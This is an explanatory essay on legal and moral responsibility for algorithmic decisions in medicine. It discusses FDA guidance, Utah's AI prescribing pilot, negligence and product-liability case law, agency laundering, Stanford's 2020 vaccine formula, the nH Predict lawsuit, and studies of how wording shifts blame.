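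In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this test. The law refers to "recommendations", and the agency had previously taken the plural to mean that exempt software should offer more than one option. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add inappropriate options just to make a list, but more unregulated software can now present a doctor with one answer to accept or reject. Lawton and colleagues warned that this design would leave clinicians taking the blame.

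### Whether Utah licensed a machine

A Utah statute lets the state's AI office make "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies that want to test a product. For the state's prescribing pilot, Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The laws haven't changed, so another company that did the same thing without an agreement could face penalties.

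The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", so Utah's pilot depends on federal officials continuing not to intervene.

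Critics see this as effectively licensing a machine. The Utah Department of Commerce encouraged that view when it announced that Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". Associations of physicians and pharmacists responded that AI "should NOT be making care decisions".

Utah made its agreement with the company Doctronic and, strictly speaking, hasn't licensed the company's software. A licence gives a doctor duties as well as permission, and the state's board can question, discipline or suspend the doctor. None of this applies to the software. If it renews the wrong drug, the company can lose the state's protection.

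But the critics are right about the effect. Licensing exists to stop anyone without a licence from doing certain things to patients, and in the pilot's last phase software would do one of those things, usually with no licensed person looking at the case. The state would have removed the usual requirement without putting an equivalent one on the software. For patients, this could be worse than actually licensing the software, which would at least involve an examination and a disciplinary record.

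The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI itself qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the software. But the bill contains no way to sue or discipline the AI.

### What a clinician has to answer for

When a patient is harmed, courts ask who owed the patient a duty, whether that person or organisation breached it, and whether the breach caused the harm. They usually don't need to settle who or what made the decision.

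In England, the classic test of whether a doctor was negligent comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle-relaxing drug, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use the drug. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and the hospital won. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

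Neither case involved software, but the rule is easy to apply to it. A radiologist who deferred to an AI system that wrongly classified a tumour as benign has a good defence if responsible radiologists would have relied on a system with the same track record. If they would have ordered a biopsy anyway, the AI's classification is no defence. The court would judge the doctor's choice to rely on the software and would not need to know why the software made its mistake.

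The standard of care can change with medical practice. Few doctors today would be negligent for diagnosing a rare disease without AI. But if most hospitals come to use a system that is right twice as often as a generalist, a doctor who ignores it may have to justify that. A clinician could then be sued for following the software in one case and for overruling it in another. The test in both cases would be what a responsible doctor would have done.

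### What a hospital has to answer for

Hospitals usually have to pay for negligence by the staff they employ. They can also be liable for their own negligence. The leading American case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). Dorrence Darling, an 18-year-old college football player, broke his leg in a game in Illinois. The doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast that was too tight. Darling's toes became swollen, dark and cold, but the nurses didn't check the circulation often enough and nobody called in a specialist in time. Surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee.

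The doctor settled for $40,000. The hospital argued that it could not practise medicine and so was not responsible for how a doctor treated a patient. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed and upheld a judgment of $110,000 against the hospital. The court said the jury could reasonably have found, among other things, that the hospital had too few trained nurses to notice the danger, or that its staff should have raised the alarm.

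A hospital that relies on a sepsis alert is in a similar position. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed the duties a hospital itself owes its patients, including maintaining adequate equipment and adopting adequate rules. Where hospitals have duties like these, one could be negligent if it chose a high cut-off, gave the night staff no other way to find patients with sepsis and never checked how many it missed. The patient's lawyers would not have to show that any doctor decided against antibiotics, so a court could apply negligence law to the case of the woman who scored 25 without finding that anyone made a decision about her.

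### What a manufacturer has to answer for

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product, but in the United States its liability for a medical device depends on how the device reached the market. In 1996, a doctor widening Charles Riegel's blocked artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter inflated the balloon beyond the pressure limit on its label. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred their claims because the catheter had been through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, and a state could not impose safety requirements that differed from the FDA's.

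Implantable defibrillators go through the same review, so a patient who gets a needless shock usually can't win by arguing that the manufacturer should have designed the detection rule differently. A claim that the manufacturer violated FDA requirements may survive. Manufacturers of these defibrillators therefore have some of the strongest legal protection, even though the devices are among the most independent in medicine.

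Makers of most machine-learning devices have less protection from lawsuits. In an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had let onto the market because it was substantially equivalent to an older product. Nearly all the devices in the later of the two studies of FDA-authorised devices took that route, so their makers can't rely on *Riegel* in the same way. Patients still have to prove a defect, however, and some American courts have doubted whether software is a "product".

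The EU settled that last point in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If the technology is so complex that a patient would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to the harm, the court can presume either one, provided it is likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption. This should help patients harmed by a model that nobody can explain, because their lawyers might otherwise have to find the fault among millions of weights.

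### Makers who accept liability

Some companies have offered to take responsibility for what their autonomous systems do. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal program, says it accepts liability for the program's diagnostic performance and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, because they are best placed to manage the risk. Family doctors have good reason to want this, since a doctor who has never learned to read retinal photographs can't sensibly guarantee a result that the program was built to produce without a doctor.

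Such a promise covers only some of what can go wrong. The company would naturally be the one to pay if the program clears a patient who has serious retinopathy, but the practice is at fault if the program recommends that she see a specialist and the practice never tells her.

When the Utah pilot began, Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance that covered its AI. But a summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* from Stanford's law school points out that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, which leaves it unclear who would be accountable for an error. A court might refuse to enforce the disclaimer, but a patient reading the terms would reasonably conclude that Doctronic wanted to prescribe like a doctor without accepting a doctor's liability.

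### Forbidden to decide, but not answerable

The rules that restrict automated decisions differ in what they cover, but they are all addressed to people and organisations.

| Rule | What it restricts or requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The organisation responsible for the data |
| UK Act of 2025 | The same, with tighter limits for health data | The organisation responsible for the data |
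| California's SB 1120 | Software that refuses, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | Health plans and insurers |
| Illinois's therapy law | AI that makes independent therapeutic decisions | Therapists and anyone offering therapy |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI must allow human oversight | Makers, and organisations that use the systems |

*Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the British regulator's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously. The headline describes the AI as making the decisions and the company as responsible for them, and the law in the table is similar.

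People who think AI can't make decisions can still make sense of the Illinois ban by reading it as an instruction to therapists about their own work. Otherwise, on their view, the law bans something that never happens. A law against choosing jurors' verdicts by tossing a coin would similarly forbid jurors to leave a matter to the coin when they ought to consider it themselves, but it would not show that coins can decide cases. So these laws show that legislators think software can settle what happens to a patient, but not that they think it has reasons or intentions.

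The laws also fit poorly with the view that whoever decides must answer for the result. The CJEU said that producing a score was a decision, but nobody took this to mean that the score could be sued. The law has long treated animals in a similar way. If a dog bites a visitor, its owner may have to pay for what the dog did.

Legislators could make software legally responsible, as they did with companies, which can own property and be sued although they have no minds. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the European Commission didn't take it up. The money to pay compensation would still have had to come from the robot's maker, its owner or an insurer, all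 of whom a patient can already pursue.

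## What changes when people say that the algorithm decided

Patients usually learn who made a decision from a nurse, a letter or a press office rather than from the law. If they are told that an algorithm decided, they may not think to ask who chose it or set its rules, which is one reason Hill objected to this way of talking. But calling the algorithm "only a tool" can also protect an organisation, by drawing attention to the doctor who used it and away from the company that told the doctor how to use it.

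### When blaming an algorithm becomes agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, describe agency laundering as distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by attributing the decision to an algorithm. They compare it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business so that all of it looks legal. Their fuller account, *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, sets five conditions. Applied to a hospital, they are:

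1. The hospital is morally responsible for some matter, such as which patients get treatment first.
2. It gives a program, a committee or a person a causal role in that matter.
3. It suggests, openly or by implication, that this program, committee or person is neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
4. It thereby obscures how far its own actions caused the result.
5. It therefore fails to give a proper account of something it is responsible for.

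The main example is about a committee rather than a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish courses on phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things released. The head has the power to do this but doesn't want to anger the colleagues who teach the courses, and so appoints a committee of people known to oppose the courses. When the colleagues complain, the head says that the committee decided. The colleagues can no longer examine the head's real reasons, because all the head seems to have done is appoint a committee.

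If the head had appointed a committee out of a commitment to democratic governance, the appointment would not be laundering, even if the head could guess the outcome. The head would only have to explain the choice to delegate, and nothing would hide that choice.

An organisation can launder its agency by this definition even if it made a good decision. The head, for example, may be right about phlogiston and still be laundering. Simply blaming the computer doesn't count as laundering. Rubel and colleagues call that a straightforward denial of responsibility, and think laundering is more insidious because it stops other people from demanding reasons. They add that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way of laundering. A company does this if it sells a toy that learns without testing whether the toy might knock over a toddler, and then hides that choice by saying that nobody could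 have predicted what the software would learn.

Rubel and colleagues also describe a court that used a score without laundering. A Wisconsin judge referred to a COMPAS risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The state's supreme court accepted this because the judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the sentence. A doctor who cites a sepsis score and then describes how the patient looked at the bedside does much the same. They concede that the judge may have found those reasons after deciding on the sentence, but a defendant can at least challenge reasons that a judge has stated.

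### Stanford Medicine's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine for its first round. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reported that the list of people to be vaccinated included only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors still in training. Many residents treated Covid patients. The chief residents said the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

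When the residents protested on 18 December, a manager named Tim Morrison told them "our algorithm" clearly hadn't worked, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Some protesters took up the idea and shouted "Algorithms suck!"

The algorithm was a points formula. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes a slide, which the hospital confirmed, showing that each employee got a score between 0 and 3.48 and that those with higher scores had priority for the vaccine. The formula gave points for age, favouring people over 65 or under 25, and for how common Covid was in the person's job and department. It also took account of state health guidelines.

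Most residents are too old for one age bonus and too young for the other. They also move between departments. In the paper's earlier report, *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation*, a chief resident said this left them with no assigned location, so they got no priority based on where they worked.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between these two problems. Suppose age and department are each worth up to 1 point. A 68-year-old who sees patients by video gets 1 for age and 0.4 for a clinic with a moderate amount of Covid, for a total of 1.4. A 29-year-old resident who puts Covid patients on ventilators gets nothing for age and, with no department on file, nothing for exposure. Entering the department would correct this mistake in the data and might add 0.9, but the resident would still be behind the 68-year-old because of the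 weight on age. Somebody at Stanford chose that weight, which was a judgement about whom to protect.

Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, later explained that a hospital puts younger staff lower on the priority list if it gives more weight to the risk of severe illness, and a different group lower if it gives more weight to direct care of Covid patients. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents would have been included in the first 10,000 doses. The leaders hadn't recognised that age would keep nearly all of them out of the first 5,000.

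That is a much better explanation than "the algorithm didn't work", because the formula did what its designers had written. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) compares blaming the formula to blaming a hammer for missing the nail. Andrew Beam of Harvard told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have found the problem beforehand by asking staff to enter their age, job and level of training, and then checking who ranked highest.

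On both the tool view and the functional view, the software decided nothing in this case, because people chose every rule in the formula. Descriptions of the incident still often made AI the actor. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, calls the formula rules-based but lists its technique as machine learning. An automatic classification in the database names AI as the main cause, although another entry in the same record rates the system's autonomy as low. One headline in the database was "Stanford algorithm decided to vaccinate only seven of its frontline COVID-19 workers", whereas another reported that the hospital had distributed vaccine to administrators.

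It is less clear whether Stanford laundered its agency. The hospital was responsible for the list, relied heavily on the formula to produce it, and presented the formula as a way to make the list fair. By blaming the formula, its leaders obscured their own part. Karen Hao, who had reported on the formula for *MIT Technology Review*, told Wood in *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* that it wasn't very complex. She said that leaders who called it complicated were failing to acknowledge that they had put their own priorities into code.

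But on the day of the protest the leaders also emailed staff to apologise and take "complete responsibility". A hospital that does this and then explains its formula has mostly given the account Rubel and colleagues ask for. The hospital's explanation still had a gap, because Sehgal declined to say whether the leaders had known about the error. The chief residents wrote that the leaders had found it on the Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before Friday. Sehgal said the mistake was that people published lists meant for review and treated them as final. In either version, somebody let the list go out, which a fault in the formula doesn't explain.

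Other hospitals avoided the problem by not using formulas. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, the University of California, San Francisco, asked a group of doctors, administrators and ethics experts to set priorities, and just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents. Kaiser Permanente said it had never considered an algorithm. These cases are weak evidence against formulas, because a formula that gave more weight to exposure could have produced a similar list, and a committee can hide someone's choices just as well, as the phlogiston example shows. Stanford's residents complained as much about having no representative among the people deciding as about how the formula calculated priority.

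### "Physicians decided": the nH Predict lawsuit

Suppose an insurer says that its software only informs its doctors, but rates doctors lower when they depart from its predictions. The doctors' names will be on decisions that the insurer's policy has largely determined. People suing UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, allege something close to this.

The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for people covered by Medicare, most of them over 65. After leaving hospital, a member may need several weeks in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long it will pay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict in making that decision.

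In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, the plaintiffs say that nH Predict estimates how long a patient should need care by comparing the patient with earlier patients who had similar demographics. They allege that this estimate is the main factor in how much care a patient gets, and that UnitedHealth forces the nurses and physicians who review claims to follow it precisely. UnitedHealth denies this and says that "physician medical directors, not AI" made the decisions. As of August 2026, no court had ruled on which side was right.

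In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did. Without that wording, the two claims would probably have failed.

UnitedHealth then asked to address first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in its *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how the program works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated,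 paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care, including medical directors. It does not have to disclose the source code, the data or the program's rules.

The company objected that the plaintiffs relied on a "faulty premise", namely that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. The court said the two sides could argue about that later.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show that software refused the claims, because UnitedHealth could have told its physicians to be stricter at the same time. The company also gave evidence, which the plaintiffs didn't rebut, that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care. If the Senate's figure includes those places, something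 other than nH Predict must explain part of the increase.

In May 2026 the court reset the timetable (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a defence late in the case. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one measure of their loss is the amount they overpaid for insurance.

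The staff records will probably be more useful for working out who decided than the source code would have been. Suppose nH Predict estimates a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip. On day 15 she gets an infection, and her physiotherapist reports that she can't yet stand. If a medical director can extend her stay by writing a short note, and directors who do this often face no consequences, the director decides. If each extension counts against the director's bonus, the company has decided most cases in advance, even though the software only gave an estimate and a physician signed the denial letter.

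In that second situation, the company would be using its physicians as the head of department used the committee. The definition of agency laundering covers people as well as programs, so an organisation can launder its agency as effectively by saying "a physician decided" as by saying "the algorithm decided". But if UnitedHealth's account is correct, the company is simply delegating, and its medical directors answer for their own judgements. California's SB 1120 is meant to prevent the laundering by requiring a clinician to consider the individual patient.

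### Whether the wording shifts blame

All this assumes that people's judgements depend on the words they hear. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three relevant studies, partly inspired by the Stanford case.

The first study had 180 participants. Each read about three incidents in which an AI did something wrong, and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI got about 8 per cent and the company 35 per cent. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more responsibility and the company less. But they had all read the same descriptions, so this was a difference between people, not an effect of wording.

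The second study, with 163 participants, did vary the wording. One of its two stories was about a university's vaccine list. Some participants read that "Tay determined the order" of vaccination, and that Tay was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Others read that the university used an AI program to determine the order. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the AI's fault at an average of 3.0 with the personal details and 2.4 without them, a small effect (Cohen's f² of 0.03). The details didn't reduce the company's rated fault, which averaged 6.0 with them and 5.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

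In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For some of them it was "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. They again divided up 100 per cent of the responsibility:

| | "Tony" | Plain AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Team managing the AI | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| Programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Company | 23.2% | 29.5% |
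| Government | 11.1% | 11.2% |

The company's share fell by about six points, as one would expect if people use AI as a scapegoat. The differences for the AI and the company were 0.35 and 0.34 standard deviations, respectively.

This is weak evidence. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, neither difference would be statistically significant. A study needs about 130 people in each group to detect an effect of this size four times out of five, and this one had 101 in total. The shares of blame also had to add up to 100, so any extra blame for the AI had to come from another party. In the second study, participants could give each party as much blame as they liked, and they blamed the company no less.

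The manipulation was also much stronger than anything a hospital is likely to say. It gave Tay hobbies and a dog, and nobody at Stanford described the formula that way. The two versions of the vaccine story differed in grammar too, because Tay "determined" the order while the university used the plain program to determine it. The difference in grammar is what matters for "the algorithm decided", but the study can't separate its effect from the effect of the hobbies.

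Some experiments vary what a machine does instead of how people describe its role. Joo cites research in which people were more likely to blame robots that behaved autonomously, and other research in which people blamed manufacturers or governments more after a crash when the vehicle was more autonomous. If hospitals are like carmakers in this respect, giving software more of the work could increase the blame hospitals get.

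A more direct test would tell two groups about the woman with sepsis who scored 25. One group would read that the algorithm decided she was low-risk, and the other that the hospital had set the alert at 30. Researchers could ask participants how much the hospital was to blame, but it would be at least as useful to ask whom they would want to question. Agency laundering works by stopping people from demanding an explanation, which a blame score doesn't measure. Someone who puts much of the blame on the hospital might still write to the software company for an explanation.

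### One discharge, described in different ways

People can also launder an organisation's agency by accident. *The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston, 2023), an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that this happens when someone compares an opaque system to a person to make it easier to understand. A nurse who tells a patient that "the computer decided" may only want to keep things simple, but the patient is then less sure how to object.

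Suppose an 81-year-old man is in hospital after a fall. A learned model estimates that he has an 8 per cent chance of coming back within 30 days. The hospital's rule puts everyone below 10 per cent on the morning's discharge list, and Dr Lewis approves the list without seeing him. He lives alone, up two flights of stairs, which the model has no data about. That night he falls again. The hospital could describe his discharge to his family in any of these ways:

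| Who is named | Sentence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The system | "The algorithm decided that he could go home." | The 10 per cent rule and Dr Lewis's approval |
| The person who approved | "Dr Lewis decided that he could go home." | The estimate, the rule, and that Dr Lewis hadn't seen him |
| The organisation | "The hospital decided to send home patients with a low risk of returning." | Where the estimate came from, and that Dr Lewis could have stopped it |

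The first sentence gives the family nobody to ask. The second gives them a doctor, who may be blamed for a rule that somebody else wrote, as Lawton and colleagues feared. The third leads them to the people who can change the rule, but it would be unfair to those people if Dr Lewis had visited the man, seen that he could hardly walk and approved the discharge anyway. Hospital notes often record only "discharged home", without naming anyone.

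With more room, the hospital could write: "We send patients home if our software estimates their risk of returning at below 10 per cent. It estimated his at 8 per cent, and Dr Lewis approved his discharge without seeing him." The family can then ask why the limit is 10 per cent, whether the estimate took the stairs into account, and why the doctor didn't see him. The word "estimated" also avoids the confusion that Giubilini thinks human words can cause when applied to software. Someone who holds the functional view could still say that the model decided he was low-risk without contradicting the hospital's statement.

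A headline has room for only one name, and the hospital's is usually the best choice because the hospital can find out both who approved the discharge and how the software produced the 8 per cent figure. Dr Lewis may know only who approved the discharge, and the software can't answer questions about either.
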